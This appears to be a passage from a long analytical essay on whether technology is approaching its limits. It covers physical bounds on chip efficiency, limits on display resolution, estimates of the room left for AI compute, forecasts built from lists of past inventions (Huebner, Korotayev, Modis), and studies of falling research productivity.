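Computers reach practical limits well before Landauer's bound. Random heat can flip a bit that holds only the minimum energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computation reaches the bound only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, which would take infinitely long, and that faster operations need more energy.

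Wires now probably use more energy than the transistors they connect. Charging and discharging a wire takes roughly C × V² joules, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that today's chips have about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, with a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that wire takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's bound. At 0.1 volts, the lowest voltage they consider realistic, it would still take about 170 times the bound. Capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007.

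They combine these costs into a limit for the standard type of chip of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 processor, after adjusting for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. The energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, down from every 1.5 years before then. At the slower pace, chips would take about 21 years from 2023 to improve 200-fold, reaching the limit in about 2044. Their estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction (one standard deviation). If the limit is five times lower, chips can improve only about 40-fold and would reach it in 2037 or 2038. Efficiency would have to double every eleven months to achieve the full 200-fold gain by 2030.

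Cooling a computer doesn't evade Landauer's bound. At 0.015 K, erasing a bit releases 20,000 times less heat than at 300 K, but a refrigerator needs at least about 20,000 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room, which cancels the saving.

Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's bound, which applies when a gate discards information. An AND gate does this because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, and for such steps the minimum energy falls to zero, as *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) notes. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. However, the circuits must switch gradually to recover their energy, and they need extra memory for intermediate results, which takes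 energy to erase. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because such chips would require a very different design.

### Whether chips stop improving when shrinking ends

*End State 2030* argues that chip components will stop shrinking by 2030 because they are approaching the size of atoms. The names of chip generations make that limit sound closer than it is. In the "3-nanometre" generation, neighbouring transistor gates (the parts that switch the current on and off) are 48 nanometres apart, about 200 times the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. Ho and colleagues collect estimates that put the smallest workable gate at 0.5 to 3 nanometres, and the smallest transistor at perhaps five times that.

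The industry doesn't expect to get near those sizes soon. In the 2022 edition of its international roadmap, the spacing falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. That would fit about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area, a smaller gain than chipmakers made every two years a few decades ago. The essay is therefore roughly right that this kind of shrinking is nearly over, though mostly because it is difficult and expensive. The limit set by the size of atoms is still some way off. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* makes a stronger case about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors available for a given price doubles about every two years. According to the article, this trend has already stalled on some measures and will soon meet fundamental physical limits on others.

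Manufacturers plan to keep improving chips in other ways. Chips use two complementary kinds of transistor, which currently sit side by side, and stacking one on top of the other would save much of the area. A roadmap presented in 2023 by the Belgian research centre imec projects stacked transistors around 2032 and, around 2036, transistors whose current flows through a material only a few atoms thick. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, plans to start producing a generation of chips in 2028 that uses up to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre chips at the same speed. Chipmakers have often missed the dates on their roadmaps, but companies that make and design these chips are still investing in improvements for the 2030s.

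Another approach is to put more silicon into each package. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), against 80 billion for the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra, Next-Gen Vera CPUs Next Year* describes the source of much of the increase, which is joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. This makes the processor more powerful but doesn't by itself make each transistor cheaper or more efficient.

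Chip designers have also saved energy by using less precise numbers. A Rubin processor performs 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit numbers but only 4 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. AI systems tolerate the lower precision well. However, this method is close to its limit, because a number needs at least one bit.

A limit on one design can disappear when engineers replace that design, as an earlier forecast about transistors shows. Transistors leak a little current even when switched off. As they shrank, leakage rose from about 0.01% of the power used in switching to about 10%, and in the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that it would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. The extrapolation was correct for flat transistors, but manufacturers replaced them with transistors that have a raised fin, which the gate surrounds on three sides, and leakage fell by orders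 of magnitude. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

### When a screen is good enough

The essay also argues that products are reaching a functional limit. Screens are its best example, because researchers can measure what the eye can see. In 2025, Maliha Ashraf and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Meta measured this by moving a display towards and away from viewers and asking when they could make out fine patterns. In the centre of vision, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree of the visual field for black-and-white patterns and 53 for yellow and violet ones. Designers had long assumed 60, the figure implied by normal eyesight on an optician's chart.

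By this measure, many screens already have all the resolution most viewers can use. A phone held 30 centimetres away needs about 460 pixels per inch, which several current models have. A 44-inch television viewed from 2.5 metres needs just over 2,000 pixels across, and a 4K set has 3,840.

If someone uses that 4K set as a desk monitor 70 centimetres away, though, it shows only about 48 pixels per degree, half of what the eye can resolve. Meta's Quest 3 virtual-reality headset shows about 25 pixels per degree, so matching the eye would take nearly four times as many pixels in each direction, or about 14 times as many in total. A functional limit therefore holds only for a particular use, and whether it stops development depends on whether anyone finds a more demanding one. Even for a phone, resolution is only one property, and buyers would notice a screen that used half the power or didn't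 break when dropped.

### How much room AI has

No physical law gives a simple bound on how capable an AI system could be. Forethought's note attempts a rough bound using *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If a new program reaches the same result with a tenth of the calculations, effective compute rises tenfold. The note measures the room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

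For software, Forethought starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Extrapolating from earlier models, it assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, and that each would be as useful as one in the brain. On these assumptions, human learning is five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude because the brain isn't the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12, or a trillionfold improvement.

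For chips, the note uses a figure from Ho and colleagues, that the current type of design could improve by about two orders of magnitude. It estimates about six if chips came close to Landauer's bound, and possibly more with reversible computing. Building more chips could add about five orders of magnitude with solar power captured on Earth, and another nine if people could capture all the energy the sun emits. Because these factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add up, from 12 for software alone to 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the sun.

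The software figure is the most uncertain. If a system trained with 10²⁷ operations matched the brain's usefulness per operation, the first gap would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three, and the range would become 7 to 13. The four to ten orders of magnitude added for improving on the brain are based on judgement rather than measurement. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and sets aside human constraints, such as regulation, that could stop progress much earlier. It is also unclear what a trillion times more effective compute would achieve, since a system's abilities need not grow in proportion. The estimate still makes it hard to argue that known physics will halt AI by 2030, because even the two orders of magnitude available to ordinary chips would be a large improvement.

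Measured gaps are better for ruling out progress than for predicting it. Nobody will make a single-layer silicon cell that converts 40% of ordinary sunlight, however much they spend. The several-million-fold gap in computing shows only that the laws of physics leave room for improvement, and people may never find an affordable way to use most of it. Several mature technologies are within a factor of two of a bound, which supports the view that parts of technology are nearly complete. Extending that view to all significant technology would also require showing that the wide gaps are not worth closing and that designs close to a bound will have no successors, although the tungsten filament, the flat transistor and the single-layer silicon cell have all had them.

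## Forecasts drawn from lists of past inventions and turning points

Physics limits individual technologies, but nobody has found a way to measure how far technology as a whole is from its limit. Some forecasters instead take a list of past inventions or turning points, measure how quickly the events followed one another, and extend the trend. This method covers every field at once and needs no theory of what remains to be discovered. In the best-known forecasts of this kind, progress has begun to slow or soon will, but the dates differ by more than a century.

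### Huebner's count of innovations

Adler (2005) reports in *Entering a dark age of innovation* that Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, noticed that promised advances kept arriving later than predicted and wondered whether technology had a limit. Huebner (2005) investigated this in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, using Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's chronology *The History of Science and Technology*, which lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 events after the Dark Ages, from 1453 to 2003, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. This rate of innovation peaked in the 19th century and fell throughout the 20th, even though education improved and more people than ever worked in research.

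Huebner thinks technology as a whole will reach an economic limit before a physical one. He reasoned that if technology has a limit and the population stays constant, the rate of innovation will follow a bell curve. It starts near zero, is highest halfway to the limit, and returns towards zero as the limit approaches. A larger population should move along the curve faster, so he made the bell taller and narrower as population grows:

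r = k₁ × P^k₂ × e^(−k₃ × [P^k₂ × (t − m)]²)

Here r is the number of events a year per billion people, P is the world's population in billions, t is the year and m is the centre of the bell curve. The best fit to the yearly data gave k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and m = 1832. The part before the e grows with population, and the part from the e onwards shrinks as the date moves away from 1832. The table applies the formula to the peak year, to 1963, when world population was growing at its fastest percentage rate, and to 2024.

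| Year | Population (billions) | Growing part | Shrinking part | Events per billion people | Total events in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.8 | 0.96 | 16 | 23 |
| 1963 | 3.2 | 21.6 | 0.54 | 12 | 38 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 28.8 | 0.10 | 3 | 23 |

Huebner calculated the level of technology by multiplying the rate by the population and adding up the results over all years, past and future. By this reckoning, the world had reached 85% of the economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038, which puts it at about 93% in 2030. The formula still gives about 20 events for 2030, nearly as many as in 1873, so invention does not end then even under this forecast.

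Dividing by population makes a large difference to these results. The rate per head peaks in 1873, but the total number of events on the same curve, shown in the last column of the table, keeps rising for another century, to about 41 a year around 1980. Huebner noted that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages, though he told Adler that he was not predicting a new dark age. Perhaps 300 million people were alive during the Dark Ages, so three per billion meant about one event a year, compared with 23 in 2024.

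### Where Huebner's limit comes from

Events per head do fall in the data, but the limit results from fitting a bell curve to them. The area under any bell curve is finite, so the total number of events is always finite too, although a very wide bell would put the limit far away.

If the world produced 40 events every year while its population grew, the rate per head would fall even though invention never ended. Huebner's fitted curve is close to this pattern from 1963 to 1990, when it stays between 38 and 41 events a year. Most of the later fall, from about 35 events in 2003 to 23 in 2024, lies beyond the end of his data.

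Huebner compared his curve with unlimited growth by fitting an exponential to the part of the curve before 1873. In 2004 the exponential reaches about 90% of the supposed limit, and his own curve reaches 85%. The yearly figures differ more, at about 53 events for the exponential and 34 for his curve. His list is therefore evidence against unbroken exponential growth, but it doesn't show what replaced it.

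If 7,198 events were 85% of the total, the limit is about 8,500, which leaves only about 1,300 still to come. But that limit counts only events that would be listed in a particular kind of book. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify innovations described on Wikipedia and found 54,079 up to 1999. A compiler who includes smaller events will get a longer list, and a fit to that list would give a higher limit.

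The formula also makes the limit depend on the number of people. The events under the bell curve add up to about 6,400 for a constant population of one billion, and twice that for two billion. If nature or economics allowed only a fixed number of worthwhile technologies, a larger population would find them sooner but would not find more in total.

### What the count includes and leaves out

Huebner argued that his method understates the decline. The chronology lists 37 space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003 as separate entries, although most added little to the first. Removing such entries would lower the recent rate further. Dividing by income instead of population would also make the decline steeper, because world output per head grew almost tenfold during the 20th century while population grew less than fourfold.

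The pattern also appears in a second book. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, in 2012 Woodley compared Huebner's series with the figures in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a separate inventory of great works and discoveries, and found a correlation of 0.865. This is good evidence that historians broadly agree on which periods were inventive. But Murray's inventory stops at 1950, so it can't be used to check the last half-century of Huebner's data.

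World population is a poor measure of how many people are trying to invent. Buera and colleagues found that over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced half the world's innovations with less than a tenth of its people. When population grows quickly in countries where few people have the schooling or money to do research, the worldwide rate of innovation per person falls even if every inventor is as productive as before. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, similarly argued that people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population.

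The newer list shows different trends in different countries. Innovations per head rose steadily for two centuries in the United States, but they have stagnated in Britain since the decades after the first Industrial Revolution, and they fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. An economic limit on technology would not easily explain why the leading country is the one still speeding up. National causes, such as war and the movement of scientists, seem a better explanation for the European declines.

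Huebner tried to avoid the problem of population in poor countries with a second measure, the number of patents granted to US residents divided by the US population. It peaked in 1916, and he thought it looked more like a bell curve than an exponential. But Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that the rate halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. John Smart, of the think tank Acceleration Studies Foundation, added newer figures and got 95% of the peak. By 2019 US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, compared with fewer than 400 at the peak on Huebner's chart. A bell curve would have kept falling. Changes in patent law and company strategy also affect the count, so neither the fall nor the recovery proves that Americans' inventiveness changed.

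Smart's main objection was that chronologies leave out a growing share of progress because machines now do much of the work. Designing, making and supplying a modern car takes vast amounts of computation, and nobody records the results as inventions. Bailey notes that a Model T and a Toyota Prius both count as cars but have very different technology under the bonnet. Huebner replied to Adler that it makes no difference whether people or machines innovate, and that anything too small for historians of technology to notice "is probably a minor event".

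His reply works for a single improvement but not for a long series of them. Solar panels became far cheaper during the 2010s through thousands of small changes in manufacturing. Together these changes altered the world's electricity supply, but a chronology might list none of them, because counting events favours technologies that arrive all at once.

Huebner compares technology to a tree. He thinks people have found the trunk and most of the main branches, such as transport and energy, and are now filling in the twigs. This is close to the view of Glass and Horgan and has the same weakness, because it leaves out any branch that nobody has found yet.

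Huebner also suggested that his data may instead show people approaching the limits of the human brain. On this explanation, people receive far more information than they can process, so giving them more will not make them more inventive. The shortage would then be in an input to invention, the capacity to process information. Huebner lists things that might relieve it, including artificial intelligence, tools that filter information, and genetic engineering. His data fit this explanation as well as they fit an economic limit. Discoveries made by AI systems since then provide a way to test the explanation.

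### Turning points and the date 2029

Huebner counted thousands of events, while other writers choose a few dozen at most as the greatest turning points in history and look at the gaps between them. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made this approach famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One of his charts plots 27 turning points, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, with the age of each event on one axis and the time to the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil expects change to become so fast around 2045 that it transforms human life, a moment he calls the *singularity*. He dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, but his own chart also depends on someone's choice of events.

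Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 turning points a year, and fitted this curve:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here y is the number of turning points per year and t is the date. The formula gives about one turning point per century in 1829, two hundred years before the final date, and about one per thousand years in AD 29, two thousand years before it. The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates (R² = 0.999).

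Korotayev, a Russian historian and sociologist, initially had serious doubts about how people chose and dated the events in such lists, but a second list, of 20 turning points, changed his mind. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled it in Moscow at about the time that Modis, in Geneva, compiled the list behind Kurzweil's chart. Neither knew of the other's work, and their original lists had no sources in common. Only one event has practically the same name and date in both. Yet Panov's list fits almost the same formula, with a final date of 2027 and again an R² of 0.999.

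This agreement is the best evidence that the lists capture something real, and other data support a long acceleration. World population, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events, also grew hyperbolically for many centuries. But a habit of compilers could produce the same formula. When the constant is about 2, the gap after each event is about half the time remaining to the final date, so each event lies about half as far from that date as the one before. If a compiler includes one event from between 50 and 100 years ago, one from between 100 and 200, one from between 200 and 400, and so on, because older events seem less distinct, the gaps will roughly halve each time. The formula will then fit well, with a final date near the compiler's lifetime, even if important events happened at a steady pace.

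Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently, but both did so shortly after 2000 and therefore looked back from the same moment. Earlier attempts listed by Korotayev partly fit the suspicion. The American historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, calculated a final date of 1921, although another version gave 2025. Sergey Grinchenko, writing in 2001, got 1981. Panov himself, using a different method on his own list, got 2004.

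The high R² is little evidence that the formula fits the most recent gaps, which matter most for the final date. The events range in age from ten billion years to a few decades, and almost any formula with longer gaps between older events will account for most of that range. Moving the final date by 20 years changes the time between it and the invention of agriculture by only about 0.2%, so the date depends mainly on the last few gaps. The formula fits those gaps much less closely. After the cluster of modern physics, electricity and cars, it gives 63 years to the next turning point, compared with 50 in the list. After the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, it gives 38 years, compared with 45 in the list.

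Extending the formula from the last event on the list, the Internet in 1995, gives further turning points in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could match some of these dates to real events, such as deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and the first mRNA vaccines in 2020. Modis counts only one turning point since 1995. The method has no rule for deciding which count is right, so the formula is hard to refute.

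### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

The formula, taken literally, predicts infinitely many turning points a year in 2029. Korotayev rejects this and thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, mainly because world population once followed the same kind of curve and then slowed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since AD 1 that became infinite on 13 November 2026. A rounded version of their formula, 215,000 million divided by the years remaining to 2027, gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the true figure of 3.7 billion. For 2020 it gives 31 billion, about four times the true figure. Growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, as families had fewer children, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

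The comparison shows that a hyperbola can fit a thousand years of data and then fail within a few decades. It supports Korotayev's view that the acceleration cannot continue up to 2029. But the slowdown is his inference, because a hyperbola has no inflection point and doesn't describe what happens after its final date. Population departed from its curve half a century before that curve's final date, and technology might do so earlier, later or more gradually. Korotayev thinks the slowing has already begun, and cites several studies of slower economic and technological growth since the 1970s, including Huebner's.

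His own theory implies a later date. He argues that population and the rate of turning points are part of one process, since more people means more inventors and new technology can support more people. An appendix derives a rate of turning points proportional to population. If so, slower population growth would end the hyperbolic acceleration, but the rate would keep rising slowly as long as population did. It would start to fall only when population does, which United Nations projections put in the 2080s.

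Korotayev later co-wrote *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020), which used technological changes since 40,000 BCE to calculate a much later final date, 2106. The three researchers also interpret this date as a zone of inflection without exceptionally fast growth. In *Dynamics of Technological Growth Rate and the Forthcoming Singularity*, they report that the same formula fits this history with an R² of 0.99.

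*The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* predicts that a powerful new acceleration in technology will begin after the 2030s, with a slowdown only in the late 21st and early 22nd centuries. The forecast rests on a theory that technology advances in very long cycles. In this theory, the ageing of the world's population first drives the acceleration and later slows progress. So one researcher has used the same type of curve to reach final dates 77 years apart, with opposite implications for the 2030s. The results differ because the lists of events and the accompanying theories differ.

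### Modis and the gaps between milestones

Theodore Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, draws the opposite conclusion from them. In 2002 he argued that the rate of change was at its peak and would soon decline. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) repeats the exercise for human history alone. Modis gathered 128 events from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, a few other scientists, himself and a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose list he checked and edited. He then grouped the events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023.

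Modis wants to measure *complexity*, which he defines as a system's capacity to take in information at a given time. Nobody can measure that for a whole society, so he derives it from the gaps. He assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumes that all 14 are equally important, since each is among the greatest in history. It follows that

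complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

He dates the Industrial Revolution to 1800, 103 years before the milestone of modern physics. With a constant of 1, it therefore added 1/103, or 0.0097. The Internet came 28 years before AI, so it added 1/28, or 0.036.

He then fits the yearly-gain version of the logistic curve, which rises to a peak and falls away symmetrically. The horizontal axis shows the number of the milestone instead of the date:

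C(x) = M × α / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) × (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, gives the constants as M = 0.1849, α = 0.8119 and x₀ = 13.71. The peak therefore lies between the Internet (number 13) and AI (number 14). For AI, α(x − x₀) is 0.8119 × 0.29, or 0.235. The two brackets are then 1.79 and 2.27, and their product is 4.06. Dividing Mα, which is 0.150, by 4.06 gives C = 0.037. The interval to the next milestone is 1 / 0.037, or 27 years, which puts it in about 2050. The same steps give the other figures in the last column.

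| Milestone | Date | Actual years to the next | Years to the next on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 | 318 |
| 10. Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 |
| 11. Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 74 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 |
| 13. Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 29 |
| 14. Artificial intelligence | 2023 | Not yet known | 27 |
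| 15. Unknown | About 2050 | – | 35 |
| 16. Unknown | About 2085 | – | 57 |

Milestone 17 would follow in about 2142. Modis suggests that the one in 2050 might combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. His curve is symmetrical, and he told Adler that he expects as much change still to come as has already happened.

The gaps in his list never lengthen, and the most recent is the shortest, so the decline he forecasts does not appear in the data. It comes from his choice of a curve that must eventually fall, just as Huebner's limit came from the choice of a bell curve. His curve also fits some gaps poorly despite its R² of 0.98. For example, it gives 74 years for the gap after modern physics, but the list has 46.

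Modis defends the choice of curve with an argument from physics. A cup of coffee is simple to describe when the cream sits on top and when it has fully mixed in, but complex in between, while the cream swirls. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The physicist Sean Carroll and others have made this argument about closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings. Human society is not closed, since the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun, and Modis accepts that his milestones describe an open system. Even where the argument holds, it doesn't show when complexity will peak. Modis also applies it to the solar system, whose complexity he expects to peak about halfway through a lifetime of some ten billion years.

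Modis's definition also makes a milestone's complexity depend entirely on when the next one arrives, which leads to strange results. If AI had come in 2033, the Internet would have added 1/38 instead of 1/28, though the Internet itself would be the same. Modis acknowledges this effect. In the 2026 article he calls the milestones only an approximate guide, and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

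### How Modis's forecasts have done

Modis has made forecasts that others can check. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in a journal in 2022) updated his original study after twenty years. He had fitted two curves to the earlier list, and they fitted about equally well except at the latest point. The logistic curve put the next milestones at about 2033 and 2078, while the exponential put them at 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis saw nothing after 1995 comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy, so he concluded that the exponential had failed. Both there and in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields.

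Modis now dates the AI milestone to 2023. He correctly named AI in advance, though many others expected it too. The logistic curve put the milestone ten years too late and the exponential put it 14 years too early, so the timing favours the logistic only slightly. The exponential was far off on the number of milestones, since it predicted five by 2021 and Modis counts none. But Modis himself decides what counts. If he had dated AI to 2012, when deep learning began to outperform older methods, the gap after the Internet would be 17 years and the exponential would have come closer.

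The new fit also moves the peak from the Internet to a point most of the way towards AI. If forecasters are always near the end of a rising series, one would expect the peak to shift towards the present when a new event is added. Another milestone of this size before 2030 would probably move the peak again.

### What lists of events can establish

Applied to the years around 2030, the four forecasts give incompatible answers.

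| Forecast | Events used | When the pace peaks | Expected around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner | 7,198 since 1453 | 1873 per head, about 1980 in total | About 93% of the limit reached |
| Korotayev | 27 since the formation of the Milky Way | By about 2029, and perhaps decades earlier | Slowing |
| Grinin and colleagues | Technological changes since 40,000 BCE | Around 2106 | Start of a new acceleration |
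| Modis | 14 since the domestication of fire | Between 1995 and 2023 | No new milestone until about 2050 |

Much of the disagreement begins with the choice of events, and even one author's list can change between studies. Modis's original study put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire at 325,000. His new one reverses their order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. These changes barely affect his forecast, because the early gaps are so long that their complexity is close to zero. The result therefore depends on the six milestones since the Renaissance, as Modis himself says. He estimates three constants from the five gaps between them, so one disputed date can change the forecast by decades.

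Memory also distorts the lists. Modis raised this problem in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what either was, and wrote that fading memory alone could explain why milestones seem to crowd together near the present. He later answered that the greatest events are remembered, and that few could have been forgotten in the short time since the Renaissance. This is persuasive for the printing press and the steam engine, but it doesn't address the opposite error of overrating recent events. That error may affect his own list, which now includes social media alongside AI in its fourteenth milestone.

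The lists can also miss very recent events because historians have not yet recognised them. Buera and colleagues end their list in 1999 for this reason. Huebner used events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004, so his counts for the last few years are probably too low. This could make his curve fall faster at the end, but it cannot explain a decline that began in the 1870s.

The long decline Huebner found still needs an explanation, and the simplest is that each discovery takes more effort than it used to. His data cannot measure that effort well, because most people are not inventors and the entries in a chronology differ enormously in importance. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested to Adler that tracking capabilities would be more direct, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing, only some of which have grown exponentially. Comparing such a measure with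 the number of researchers working on it would show how much progress each researcher achieves, without having to decide which events were important.

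## Studies of how much progress each unit of research buys

Four economists, among them the Charles Jones whose model of recipes appears above, have made that comparison for several technologies and for the United States as a whole. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, concluded that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply. They start from an identity:

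growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The growth rate is the percentage by which a technology improves each year, and research productivity is that percentage divided by the research effort behind it. If effort doubles while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity halves.

The identity lets them test the assumption in Paul Romer's 1990 model that research productivity stays constant. If it does, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer wrote that theory alone could not show whether research opportunities were running out.

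### What the studies measured

Bloom and colleagues usually measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, it can hire no more people than before, so raw spending would overstate the increase in effort. Dividing by pay also partly adjusts for talent, since less able recruits should earn less and therefore add less to measured effort.

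The table gives figures from an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). For diseases, they measured research effort by the number of clinical trials. For the whole economy, they measured progress by *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

| Field | Period | Measure of progress | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
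|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6-fold | 12-fold |
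| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number approved each year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Productivity fell by more than effort rose where progress itself slowed, as with corn, and by less where progress sped up.

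Some of these results depend heavily on what counts as research. If all publications on cancer count as effort, and not only clinical trials, research productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2, after rising until the mid-1980s. For cotton, including research on pests and weeds turns the decline into a rise of 1.3% a year. Research productivity for the other crops still declines on this broader measure, but less.

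Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by about 10% a year on average. The researchers consider these data less reliable than the case studies, but included them because a few hand-picked technologies might not be typical.

### The chip case

Moore's law gives the cleanest example, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades. In the exponential formula, that is a growth rate of 35% a year (ln 2 / 2). Meanwhile the research effort of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold over those 43 years, and the yearly rate of decline is

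ln 18 / 43 = 2.89 / 43 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Bloom and colleagues give 6.8%. At that rate, the progress each researcher achieves halves about every ten years.

The 18-fold figure includes some research that had little to do with transistor density. In 1970 three quarters of Intel's patents concerned semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% did. When Bloom and colleagues scaled each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Intel's effort rose 347-fold on the narrow count, but this mostly reflects its growth from a start-up that did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

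### What rising effort implies about a limit

None of this shows that chips are approaching a ceiling. Near a ceiling, density would grow more slowly, but it kept growing at 35% a year, and only the research effort needed to sustain that rate rose. Effort grew by 6.7% a year, so each doubling of density took about 14% more effort than the last, a modest increase.

Suppose the difficulty of the next improvement depends only on how far the technology has already come. If chip firms had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, growth in chip density would then have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Density would still have risen about 1,100-fold, compared with the actual rise of roughly 3 million-fold, and would have kept rising without limit, though ever more slowly. The data are therefore consistent with endless progress that requires ever more research, but also with a distant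 ceiling that would barely have affected the data so far.

Research productivity has fallen much more per unit of progress in crops than in chips. Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year, or roughly 80% over four decades, while research effort on better seed rose between 6-fold and 23-fold. Research productivity fell at a similar yearly rate in both fields, but chip researchers achieved about twenty doublings and crop researchers less than one. If either field is close to an economic limit, it is more likely to be crops.

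Research productivity in the US economy fell by about 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same growth rate. If the trend continues, each unit of research will produce about 18% less growth in 2030 than in 2026, and effort will have to rise by about 23% to compensate. The required effort rises steadily, with no sharp change around 2030. But no country can double its number of human researchers every 13 years forever, so the trend suggests that a shortage of researchers will eventually limit growth unless machines take over much of the work.

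Progress can also speed up while research productivity falls. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find", in a nutshell* argues that ideas do become harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them, through more efficient methods and more total research. Growth depends on which effect is stronger. Over the long run it has usually sped up, which suggests that people's ability to find ideas has generally grown faster than the difficulty of finding them.

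### Why research might buy less progress

The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. This seems to happen within particular technologies, where a new approach brings a burst of improvements and then fewer. Whether it applies to technology as a whole depends on how often new approaches appear. Bloom and colleagues address this with figures for the whole economy. If new fields had fully made up for the decline in old ones, total growth should have risen along with total research effort, but it did not.

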